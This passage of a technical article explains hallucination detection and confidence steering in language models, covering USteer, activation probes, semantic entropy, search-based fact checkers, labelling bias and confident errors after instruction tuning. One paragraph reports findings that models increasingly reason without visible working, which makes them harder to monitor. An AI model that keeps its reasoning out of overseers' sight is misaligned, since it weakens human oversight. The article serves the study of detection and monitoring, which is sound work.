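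This intervention adds the same vector at every token, regardless of how confident the model is or whether it is right. The best vector may also depend on the subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identifies 14 domain-specific directions and one general truth direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On SimpleQA, steering along most of the domain-specific directions helped, but steering along the general one made the model less truthful.

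### USteer: recalculating the direction for each token

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* that steering in a fixed direction works poorly for reasoning because the role of the activations changes from step to step. Their method, USteer, moves the activations in the direction that raises a confidence score fastest.

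USteer acts on a few upper layers, three in the smallest model tested. At each layer, it first applies the logit lens, normalising the layer's activation x to get z and then finding the token c that the output head would choose from z. The head has a weight vector w for each token, and c is the token with the highest w · z.

USteer then computes the confidence score:

g(z) = (w_c · z)² / ‖z‖²

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z. The score is high when z points in nearly the same direction as w_c. Strictly, the score is the squared cosine of the angle between z and w_c multiplied by the squared length of w_c, though the paper calls it a squared cosine.

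The score comes from a post-hoc detector called NCI. In their earlier study, Liu and colleagues averaged a similar score over every token of a finished answer. This average had an AUROC of only 0.66 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.63 for perplexity, so it is a fairly weak guide to which answers are wrong.

The next step is to find the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

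∇g = (2(w_c · z) / ‖z‖²) × (w_c − ((w_c · z) / ‖z‖²) z)

The second bracket is the part of w_c at right angles to z. The push therefore turns z towards w_c instead of just making it longer. USteer works back through the normalisation to get the gradient for x, and takes one step:

x ← x + α × ∇g / ‖∇g‖

The altered activation passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model picks a token in the usual way, and the process repeats for the next token.

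A two-dimensional example without the normalisation shows the effect. If z is (3, 4) and w_c is (1, 0), the score is 9/25, or 0.36. The gradient points along (0.8, −0.6), so a step with α = 0.5 moves z to (3.4, 3.7) and raises the score to 0.46.

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step the same size. Confidence therefore determines only the direction of the step, and a high-confidence activation moves as far as a low-confidence one. *Less is More* (2025) describes a more selective method that intervenes only at tokens where the model's entropy is high.

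USteer also pushes the model towards whichever token is already most likely, whether or not it is correct. It can still change the answer, because the later layers process an altered activation and one different token can change the rest of the reasoning. In one example, the model had to say why a woman who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. The unaltered model associated pets with kennels and chose "kennel". With USteer, it reasoned that something had limited her and chose the correct answer, "one choice for pet".

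### Gains on four sets of questions

The researchers tested USteer on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. As in the earlier study, any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The table shows accuracy in percent when the model always picks the most probable token. The margin is half the width of the 95% confidence interval for USteer's accuracy, in percentage points.

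| Model | Test | Questions | Standard | USteer | Margin | Net extra right answers | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 50.9 | 54.1 | 2.8 | 38 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | StrategyQA | 229 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 6.1 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 1,319 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 2.6 | 27 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AQuA | 254 | 37.8 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 2.3 | 18 | 0.9 |
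| Qwen2.5-3B | StrategyQA | 229 | 68.6 | 70.7 | 5.9 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 1,319 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 2.1 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AQuA | 254 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

USteer improved accuracy in all eight rows, but some of the gains are tiny. With it, Qwen answered five more questions correctly on StrategyQA, a 2.2-point gain, and one more on AQuA. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are too wide to establish statistical significance.

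The intervals may make the evidence look weaker than it is, because both versions answered the same questions. A better test would count how many wrong answers USteer corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Huang points out that the same net gain can come from very different rates of correction and new errors. Five corrections with no new errors would be fairly good evidence, while 25 corrections with 20 new errors could easily be chance.

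The evidence is stronger with random sampling. The researchers ran Llama on CommonsenseQA five times at each of four temperatures, and USteer raised average accuracy by 2 to 3.3 points. Most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The repeated runs reduce sampling noise, but they all use the same questions, so they provide little evidence of how USteer would do on others.

The researchers set α separately for each model and dataset, with values from 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B on AQuA to 1.5 for Qwen2.5-14B on the same dataset. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of question would therefore need labelled examples to choose α, even though the method involves no training. Three of the four test sets are validation or development sets. If the researchers tuned α on the same questions, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

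Changing the activations too much lowers accuracy. With Llama on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, accuracy rose as α increased from zero but had begun to decline by 0.5. The researchers suggest that large steps distort the activations and disrupt the model's reasoning. With a moderately wrong α, the steered model was still more accurate than the standard one on these two tests. AQuA was more sensitive to α and needed a much smaller value.

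USteer helped stronger models less, partly because they had fewer errors to correct. Across the four tests, which total 3,023 questions, it produced 80 more right answers for Llama-3.2-1B, 38 for Qwen2.5-3B, 25 for Qwen2.5-14B and 12 for Qwen3-32B. For every model, it reduced the number of wrong answers by a net 3% to 6%.

It is also unclear why the method works where it does. Llama's largest gain was on StrategyQA, but the confidence score's AUROC there was only 0.51 to 0.52 in the two layers just below the last. A score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones shouldn't be a good guide for correcting them. The gain of 11 questions may be partly luck, or changing the activations may help in some way that doesn't depend on detecting errors.

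The rival methods did better than USteer in some cases. Inference-time intervention raised Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.5 points, compared with 3.1 for USteer, and Qwen's accuracy on AQuA by 2.4 points, compared with 0.4. But USteer's results were more consistent than those of the rival methods. DoLa, for example, lowered Llama's accuracy on AQuA from 37.8% to 31.5%.

USteer was also the fastest of these methods, adding only 0.3 milliseconds to Llama's 12.5 per token. Inference-time intervention took 22.1 milliseconds. That time must partly reflect the software, because Li and colleagues show that their fixed push can be built into the model's weights in advance, with almost no extra computation per token.

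### Most of the gain comes from uncertain answers

For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers also grouped the questions in each dataset by the average probability of the tokens in the answer, then combined the groups across datasets. The table shows the net change in accuracy in percentage points. Its third row follows from the published figures. TruthX is another method that uses training to find a truth direction, but it edits more of the model's activations.

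| Answers | USteer | DoLa | Inference-time intervention | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 5% | +14.4 | +8.5 | +9.8 | +9.8 |
| Least confident 25% | +6.7 | +3.8 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Other 75% (calculated) | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| All | +2.6 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.3 |

The overall gain is a weighted average of the gains in the lowest quarter and in the rest, so USteer's average gain in the other three quarters is

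(2.6 − 0.25 × 6.7) / 0.75 ≈ 1.2 points

The least confident quarter therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain. By the same calculation, DoLa loses about 0.3 points outside that quarter. Using DoLa only on the least confident quarter would have raised its overall gain from 0.7 to about 0.95 points. To do this, a system would need a signal available during generation, because these groups can only be formed once the answers are finished.

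Inference-time intervention and TruthX don't use confidence, but like USteer, they gained most on the least confident answers. Uncertain answers are easier to change, and more of them are probably wrong before steering, so almost any helpful change to the activations should have its largest effect there. Among the least confident 5% of answers, USteer leads these two methods by 4.6 points, or about seven questions.

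Liu and colleagues warn that USteer can be less effective on confident errors, because raising the model's confidence may reinforce them. Their table can't show whether this happens, because they count an error that stays wrong as no change, even if the model becomes more confident in it. The average of 1.2 points also covers three quarters of the answers, so it could hide a loss among the most confident ones.

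USteer makes the model more confident overall. When Llama sampled at a temperature of 1, the average probability of its chosen tokens rose from 0.675 to 0.719, and the average number of different answers in five attempts fell from 2.37 to 2.20. Reporting right and wrong answers separately, instead of combining them in these averages, would show whether the model also became more confident in its remaining errors.

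Raising a model's confidence could make it answer more often without making its answers more accurate, depending on which kind of confidence the system raises. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings generally predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, pushing the activations along a direction linked to the ratings changed the model's later decisions to answer or abstain.

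USteer's score depends on the output head, so it is closer to token probabilities than to stated confidence. That is probably the better choice. In Kumaran's tests of models without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But if the model has wrongly learned that Elena Marsh won her medal in 1972, "1972" will also rank first in the upper layers, and USteer will steer the model towards it.

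## Comparing the two kinds of detection on accuracy, delay and cost

In principle, the best detector that runs after generation is at least as accurate as the best one that runs during it, because it can use every signal that was available during generation, provided the system saved it, along with the rest of the answer and any outside evidence. If a biography of Elena Marsh gives her birth year as 1931 and later has her graduating in 1940, only a detector with both passages can find the contradiction. Later text can also remove the reason for flagging an earlier step, as when a model writes "14 × 12 = 158" and corrects it two lines later.

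Published results often show better accuracy for detection during generation because the methods they compare differ in signal as well as timing. Obeso and colleagues' probe beat semantic entropy on long answers, but the probe reads activations, while semantic entropy compares sampled answers. DeepConf applied the same score during and after generation, and its accuracy was nearly the same. Acting early therefore usually offers speed and the chance to intervene, rather than better detection.

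### What access each detector needs

| Access | Examples after generation | Examples during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | FActScore, SelfCheckGPT | Searching at the end of each sentence |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity of the whole answer | DeepConf, FLARE |
| Activations | NCI | Probes for invented names and dates |
| Visible reasoning steps | RACE, TokenHD | Step verifiers in beam search |

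Companies that sell access to a model rarely expose its activations, and some also hide token probabilities. An outsider can still run the text through an open model with a probe attached, but this requires running a second model. The probes that Obeso and colleagues tested also did worse on text from larger models.

Token probabilities are easier to get but less informative in long answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probability and entropy alone separated right from wrong claims no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.71 from each measure with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference may be because they scored names and dates rather than whole claims, where most tokens have nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

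Reasoning steps help detection only if the model writes them down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are doing this less dependably. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that prompting a model to reason step by step changes the internal states that some detectors rely on, so written reasoning can also interfere with detection.

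### Checking one answer with 20 claims

Suppose a model writes a 400-token biography containing 20 claims. At 12.5 milliseconds per token, the speed Liu and colleagues measured for a small Llama model, writing it takes 5 seconds.

A probe adds almost no computation or delay, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe on one layer therefore needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 7 billion. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, timed larger probes on the same model. The probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds per answer, compared with 4.33 seconds for the model to write the answer.

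Sampling takes much more computation. Suppose the system asks about each claim separately, as Farquhar and colleagues do, with one question per claim and ten answers per question. At 15 tokens each, the 200 answers for the biography's 20 claims total 3,000 tokens, more than seven times the length of the biography. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 90 classifier calls per claim, or 1,800 in total, although comparing each new answer only with existing clusters would reduce this. The samples are independent, so running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

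The third option is to search for evidence on every claim. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark, describes this as its most expensive and most thorough method. Its version retrieves five passages per claim, so the judge would read 100 passages for this biography. *VeriFastScore* timed two such pipelines. VERISCORE took 21.4 seconds per response to find evidence and 83.0 seconds to extract and judge the claims. VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5 seconds for the same steps, and its API costs were 39% lower because it searches in larger batches.

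| Check | Extra text or evidence | Other work | Wait after the answer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in a single pass | None | 400 probe scores | Almost none |
| Ten samples per claim | 3,000 tokens written | Up to 1,800 comparisons | 38 seconds in sequence, much less in parallel |
| Search for every claim | 100 passages read | 20 searches and 20 judgements | 23 to 104 seconds |

The sampling time doesn't include the time needed to write the questions and compare the answers. The search times are averages over real responses rather than biographies with exactly 20 claims, so they are only rough estimates of the wait.

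If the third claim is false, a probe could flag it after about 60 tokens, or 0.75 seconds. The faster search pipeline would finish 28 seconds after the model started writing. A chat service using that pipeline would have to show the reader an unchecked claim for most of that time or hold back the whole answer. The delay hardly matters for a report that someone will read the next morning.

### From a detection score to a useful alarm

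On long answers, the better version of the probe catches about 70% of false entities when the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of true ones. How many of its alarms are right depends on how common false entities are. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the share of entities that are false,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are false. The probe flags 70 of these and 90 of the 900 true ones, so 70 of the 160 flagged entities, or 44%, are actually false. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

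| False entities | Alarms per 1,000 entities | Alarms that are right | False entities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 112 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 10% | 160 | 44% | 30 |
| 30% | 280 | 75% | 90 |

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false unless the detector improves too. A threshold that works well on obscure biographies could annoy users with false alarms on everyday questions.

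Semantic entropy does worse on the same test. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it detected 39% of false entities at the same false positive rate. If 10% of entities were false, about 30% of its alarms would be right.

An expensive check can also be imprecise. Obeso and colleagues measured 81% recall and a 16% false positive rate for their labelling system, which searches the web. At those rates, if 10% of entities were false, only 36% of the system's flags would be correct.

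A single score for the whole answer can hide an unsupported claim. *HalluScan* averages the strength of evidence over all the claims and subtracts the result from 1. If 19 of 20 claims have perfect support and one has none, the answer's hallucination score is only 0.05.

### Labels that favour some detectors

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies decide this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Its F1 version is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

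Suppose the reference answer is "1974" and the model writes "She won the Holt Medal in 1974." The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 2/8, or 0.25. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "the Holt Medal in 1974", the wrong answer "the Holt Medal in 1972" scores 0.8 and counts as correct.

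*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much such labels affect the results by comparing six detectors on three sets of questions, using labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In a check on 200 answers, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample was chosen to include answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers.

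With a Mistral model on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. This is a drop of 31% relative to the original score, though the paper reports 45.9%. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. With a Llama model, however, both detectors scored about 0.01 higher with the judge's labels, averaged over the three sets of questions.

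Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labelling errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. Labelling errors that are related to a detector's scores do more damage, because they can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

Length is the clearest example. If half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are correct, a detector that flags every long answer has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labels wrongly mark half of the correct long answers as hallucinations, its measured AUROC rises to 0.63, although length still doesn't predict which answers are correct.

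Detectors can benefit from labels that are biased by answer length, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven ways of labelling answers and found that the ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Language-model judges agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers and had the least length bias.

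The two studies had different results on whether answer length is still informative with better labels. In the tests by Santilli and colleagues, detectors based only on length ranked last when a language model judged the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, close to the 0.73 of semantic entropy. That study counted refusals as hallucinations, which could account for some of the effect because refusals are often longer than short factual answers.

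These findings weaken some of the older evidence for sampling methods. Santilli and colleagues list Kuhn and colleagues among those who used ROUGE-L, while Farquhar and colleagues used both word overlap and a language-model judge. Semantic entropy still outperformed perplexity after *The Illusion of Progress* changed the labels, so the ranking of the two methods seems more reliable than their exact scores.

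### Sanity checks for reasoning detectors

A detector that receives a full reasoning trace may still base its score mainly on the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Suppose a model answers the hall problem with "14 × 12 = 158", "158 − 8 = 150" and "Final answer: 150". The FORCE test changes the last line to the correct answer, 160, and the REMOVE test deletes that line. Both tests leave the multiplication error in place, so a detector that examines the reasoning should still flag the trace.

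The researchers applied the tests to eight detectors, using ten traces per question, on four sets of reasoning problems and five models. RACE, which compares reasoning as well as answers, gave unstable results. For Gemma 3 on graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.24 with FORCE, much worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing, and 0.59 with REMOVE. A version of semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50 with FORCE on every model and dataset.

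That last result follows from the design of the test, because a detector that compares answers finds no differences when every trace ends in the same one. This is acceptable if the user only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it matters for detection during generation, when there is no final answer yet. As Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed the traces one step at a time, RACE's score changed most when the answer appeared, so it would give little early warning.

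The paper's own detector, TRACT, does not use the final answer. It measures signs that the reasoning is unsettled, such as more hedging words as the trace goes on, increasingly uneven step lengths, one trace that is much longer than the others, and traces that use different words at the midpoint or the end. TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of 20 model-dataset combinations with FORCE and 14 of 20 with REMOVE, although its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

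TRACT's scores barely change between the two tests because it removes the lines that announce an answer before it computes anything, so this stability is partly a result of its design. TRACT doesn't check whether any step is correct, and it could miss wrong reasoning written in a steady, confident style. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. The labels record only whether the original answer was right, so a trace that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct.

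### Letting a cheap check choose what to search

A system can run the fast probe on every entity and use the slow search only for those the probe flags. In the earlier example with 1,000 entities, this reduces the number of searches from 1,000 to 160. At the same rate, an answer with 20 entities needs about three searches.

The combined accuracy depends on both stages. The table assumes that the search catches 64% of the false entities it checks, which is EAVer's rate for claims, and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, which is an invented figure. It also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes.

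| Method | Searches | False entities caught, out of 100 | True entities rejected, out of 900 | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for everything | 1,000 | 64 | 90 | 42% |
| Probe first, then search | 160 | 45 | 9 | 83% |

The combination wrongly flags far fewer true entities but misses more errors. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch some of those errors but require more searches. In practice, the mistakes of the probe and the search may not be independent. The probe could flag a true but obscure detail that is also hard to find on the web, in which case more than nine true entities would be rejected.

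*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends a similar cascade, in which a fast screen selects cases for retrieval, running code or expert review. It treats claims without enough evidence as "unknown", never as supported, and bases the system's response to them partly on the possible harm. It also calls for testing the complete process before using it for important decisions. This matters in the example, where the combination catches only 45%, less than the probe's 70% or the search's 64%.

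The same idea can limit how much a checker searches. *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes a checker that decides after each retrieval whether another is worthwhile. EAVer also searches selectively, and it accepted fewer unsupported claims than SAFE. But the two systems use different judges, so selective searching may not explain the better verdicts.

Other systems combine several signals into one score. Zollicoffer and colleagues paired TRACT with each of the other detectors, and the best pairing for each model raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81. They chose the best pairing after seeing the results and measured the gain over TRACT alone, so the other detector may have achieved some of that gain without TRACT. The most reliable detectors to pair with TRACT compared final answers, which TRACT does not use.

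Combining similar signals seems to help less. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trains separate detectors on different layers and attention heads of models that answer questions about images. The best combination beat the strongest earlier method in five of six comparisons, but only by 0.004 to 0.034 AUROC, and lost the sixth by 0.029. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) combines more varied signals by comparing a model's internal states with its written reasoning, which requires access to both.

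### Training a probe on a checker's verdicts

An outside checker can also work in advance, labelling a large set of answers once to train a probe that predicts the labels from the model's activations. Obeso and colleagues built their probes this way, using about 25,000 labelled samples for the main ones. The labelling is expensive, but the labelled text can be reused to train probes for other models. A probe for a Mistral model did almost as well when trained on text from a Llama model as on Mistral's own text, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02.

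Labelling only short answers saves money, but the resulting probes transfer less well. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 AUROC on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

Salehmohamed and colleagues tested the approach on questions about a supplied passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. Llama 2 wrote the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judged whether the passage supported each one. The researchers trained five probes on activations from all 32 layers. On 5,000 held-out answers, the simplest probe, which averages the activations over all layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.74. The best, a small transformer that processes each layer and then combines them, reached 0.86.

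Those probes used activations from the whole answer, up to 96 tokens, so the experiment measured detection after generation. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest that similar probes could score each token as the model writes, but they didn't test how early the probes can recognise an error. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes during generation to find hallucinated entities, and trains two more probes to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract those entities.

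A probe trained on a checker's verdicts can't look up evidence as the checker can. If Marsh's obituary appears online after training, a search can find it, but the probe still depends on what the model has learned. The probe can also copy the checker's mistakes. In the experiment by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the same Mistral judge labelled the training and test answers, and no people checked the labels. If the judge tends to reject correct answers that paraphrase the passage, a probe that does the same gets a higher score. Santilli and colleagues warn about this kind of shared bias. Testing the probe against human labels would show how much of the 0.86 comes from detecting hallucinations rather than imitating the judge.

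## When steering removes errors and when it shifts them

Steering by confidence reduces errors only if three premises hold:

- Low confidence marks errors among the outputs that the system is choosing between.
- A better continuation is within the model's reach, or the system can look up what the model lacks.
- The score still tracks the truth after the system has selected outputs for it.

If low scores don't mark errors, the system stops or replaces outputs it should have kept. If no better output is available, it can only decline to answer or replace one error with another. If selecting outputs by score makes the score a less reliable sign of correctness, the remaining errors tend to have high confidence, so a later confidence check will probably miss them.

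### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A score can have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing which of a question's traces to prune. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten traces for each. On the easy question, nine traces are right and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one trace is right and all ten score 0. Over all 20 traces the AUROC is 0.9, because most right traces belong to the easy question and most wrong ones to the hard question. Within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten traces have the same score.

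This score would work well for deciding which questions to decline. Declining the hard question raises accuracy on the questions answered from 50% to 90%. The score doesn't help with pruning, because all ten traces for the hard question have the same score.

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves a general version for systems that keep the highest-scoring of several candidates. If the score depends only on the question, the choice is random, and the expected gain is the candidates' average quality minus the original output's quality. In the paper's experiments, the extra candidates came from adding noise and were worse on average, so the gain was negative.

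Real scores are better than this, but often not by much. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on 258 questions from two maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Their main score was the logit gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the trace. A right trace scored higher than a wrong trace for a different question 80.1% of the time, but higher than a wrong trace for the same question only 58.3% of the time. The ordinary AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs it compared came from different questions. A developer who saw only the AUROC would expect pruning with this score to work far better than it can.

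The results also varied by model. The within-question AUROC, averaged over questions, was 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B. Two simpler scores, entropy and the top token's probability, averaged about 0.53 across the models. For the larger of two Gemma models, they ranked wrong traces slightly above right ones.

Some of the gap between the two comparisons comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the question with more right traces had the higher average score. The rate was 0.740 for all questions and 0.666 for questions with both right and wrong traces. Chance could explain the difference between 0.666 and the 0.615 found within questions.

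A trace's score also reflects what kind of text it contains. The average logit gap was 23.1 for digits and 14.6 for ordinary words, so a trace with more arithmetic looks more confident even when the arithmetic is wrong. The later pieces of a long word score higher than its first piece, since there are few ways to finish a word once it has begun.

Pruning wrong traces early is also difficult, because the opening tokens of a trace indicated how hard the question was but barely separated right traces from wrong ones for the same question. Signs of which traces were wrong appeared mostly near the end, when stopping a trace saves little computation.

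Zhou and colleagues therefore use the two signals for different decisions. Their system samples traces until 32 have passed a threshold on their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256, so easy questions get fewer traces. It then weights each trace's vote by confidence over the last 500 tokens. Compared with a majority vote of 256 traces, it used 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The token savings came from using the early scores, which slightly lowered accuracy. Weighting votes by the late scores added 1.1 points on average and helped four of the five models. As with DeepConf, a plain vote that stopped early might also save many of these tokens.

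*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Among attempts at equally difficult questions, stated confidence still distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. But this is an easier task than choosing among traces for one question, because equally difficult questions can differ in many other ways.

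### Confident errors after instruction tuning

Even a score that ranks traces well can miss wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026, counted such errors in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version trained further to follow instructions. All ten models answered 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The study counts an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is at least 0.95.

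The table gives the counts. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how many of a model's confident answers were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Confident answers wrong, base | Confident answers wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
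| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Instruction tuning also made the models more confident in their right answers, so the last two columns rise less steeply than the counts. Still, about one in four confident answers from the tuned Qwen3-8B was wrong. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false.

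The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but judging by its own counts, the prompt format seems to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after tuning with the usual chat format, and 864 after tuning with a bare question-and-answer prompt. Across three models, dropping the chat format removed 49% to 85% of the increase. Even without it, the tuned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none.

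The paper's tables are also inconsistent about overall accuracy. In one, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, while in another it rises on both sets of questions. Both tables show an increase in confident errors, but it is unclear whether the tuned models made more errors in total or were only more confident in the errors they made.

Resampling misses most of these errors, since 68.4% of Mistral's and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the tuned ones. The 0.51 probably applies only to confident answers, because semantic entropy did much better on the chat models that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

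All these models are small by current standards. Within the range tested, being larger didn't help. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 made more confident errors than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Is a better answer within reach?

A selector can't improve on the best output in the pool. In Mallappa's experiment, a majority vote of 16 traces solved 92.0% of 200 MATH-500 problems, and at least one trace was right for 92.5%, so a perfect selector would have solved one more problem. The gap was larger on 300 GSM8K problems, where the vote solved 91.0% and a perfect selector would have solved 98.0%. Filtering the traces by the various scores before the vote gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, and no score was consistently ahead.

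A good ranking of traces may also leave the final answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues describe a question on which four traces give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while a fifth gives the right answer and scores 2. The scoring ranks the correct trace first, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Verifier-guided search can fail even when the right step is proposed, because the verifier ranks it too low.

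Resampling often fails to correct confident factual errors. When *The Alignment Paradox* resampled such errors at a temperature of 0.7, the right answer appeared about 7% of the time for Mistral and 6% for Qwen. Raising the temperature to 1 increased these rates only to 12% and 11%.

In the same study, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 among all candidates on TriviaQA, which mostly covers well-known facts. On PopQA, which covers many obscure ones, the median rank was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. Replacing the top token with the second-ranked one wouldn't reliably fix errors even for well-known facts, because 27% to 39% of the tokens ranked second to fifth were punctuation or fragments of words.

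*The Alignment Paradox* tested five defences that require no retraining: prompting the model to admit doubt, having it review its answer, voting over several sampled answers, DoLa (which favours tokens that become more likely in the model's last layers) and abstaining when entropy is high. The test answers were all confident, and half were wrong. An error counted as removed if the model abstained, hedged or gave the right answer.

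None of the defences removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Some removed far more when they were allowed to lose more right answers, as the next table shows. The table's figures are all percentages, and Tülu 3 is a tuned version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None (control) | 3.7 | 0.2 |
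| Mistral-7B | DoLa | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Entropy threshold, tuned to keep 97% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Entropy threshold, untuned | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (control) | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DoLa | 5.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt to admit doubt | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Review of its own answer | 99.5 | 98.1 |

The control rows matter because some errors disappeared without any defence. For Mistral, DoLa removed only 2.5 points more than plain generation did.

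Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes some defences look better than they would be in use. On the full set of questions, the tuned Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. At the rates in the table, prompting it to admit doubt would remove about 1,320 errors but lose about 1,790 right answers. This would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which might well be the case for medical advice.

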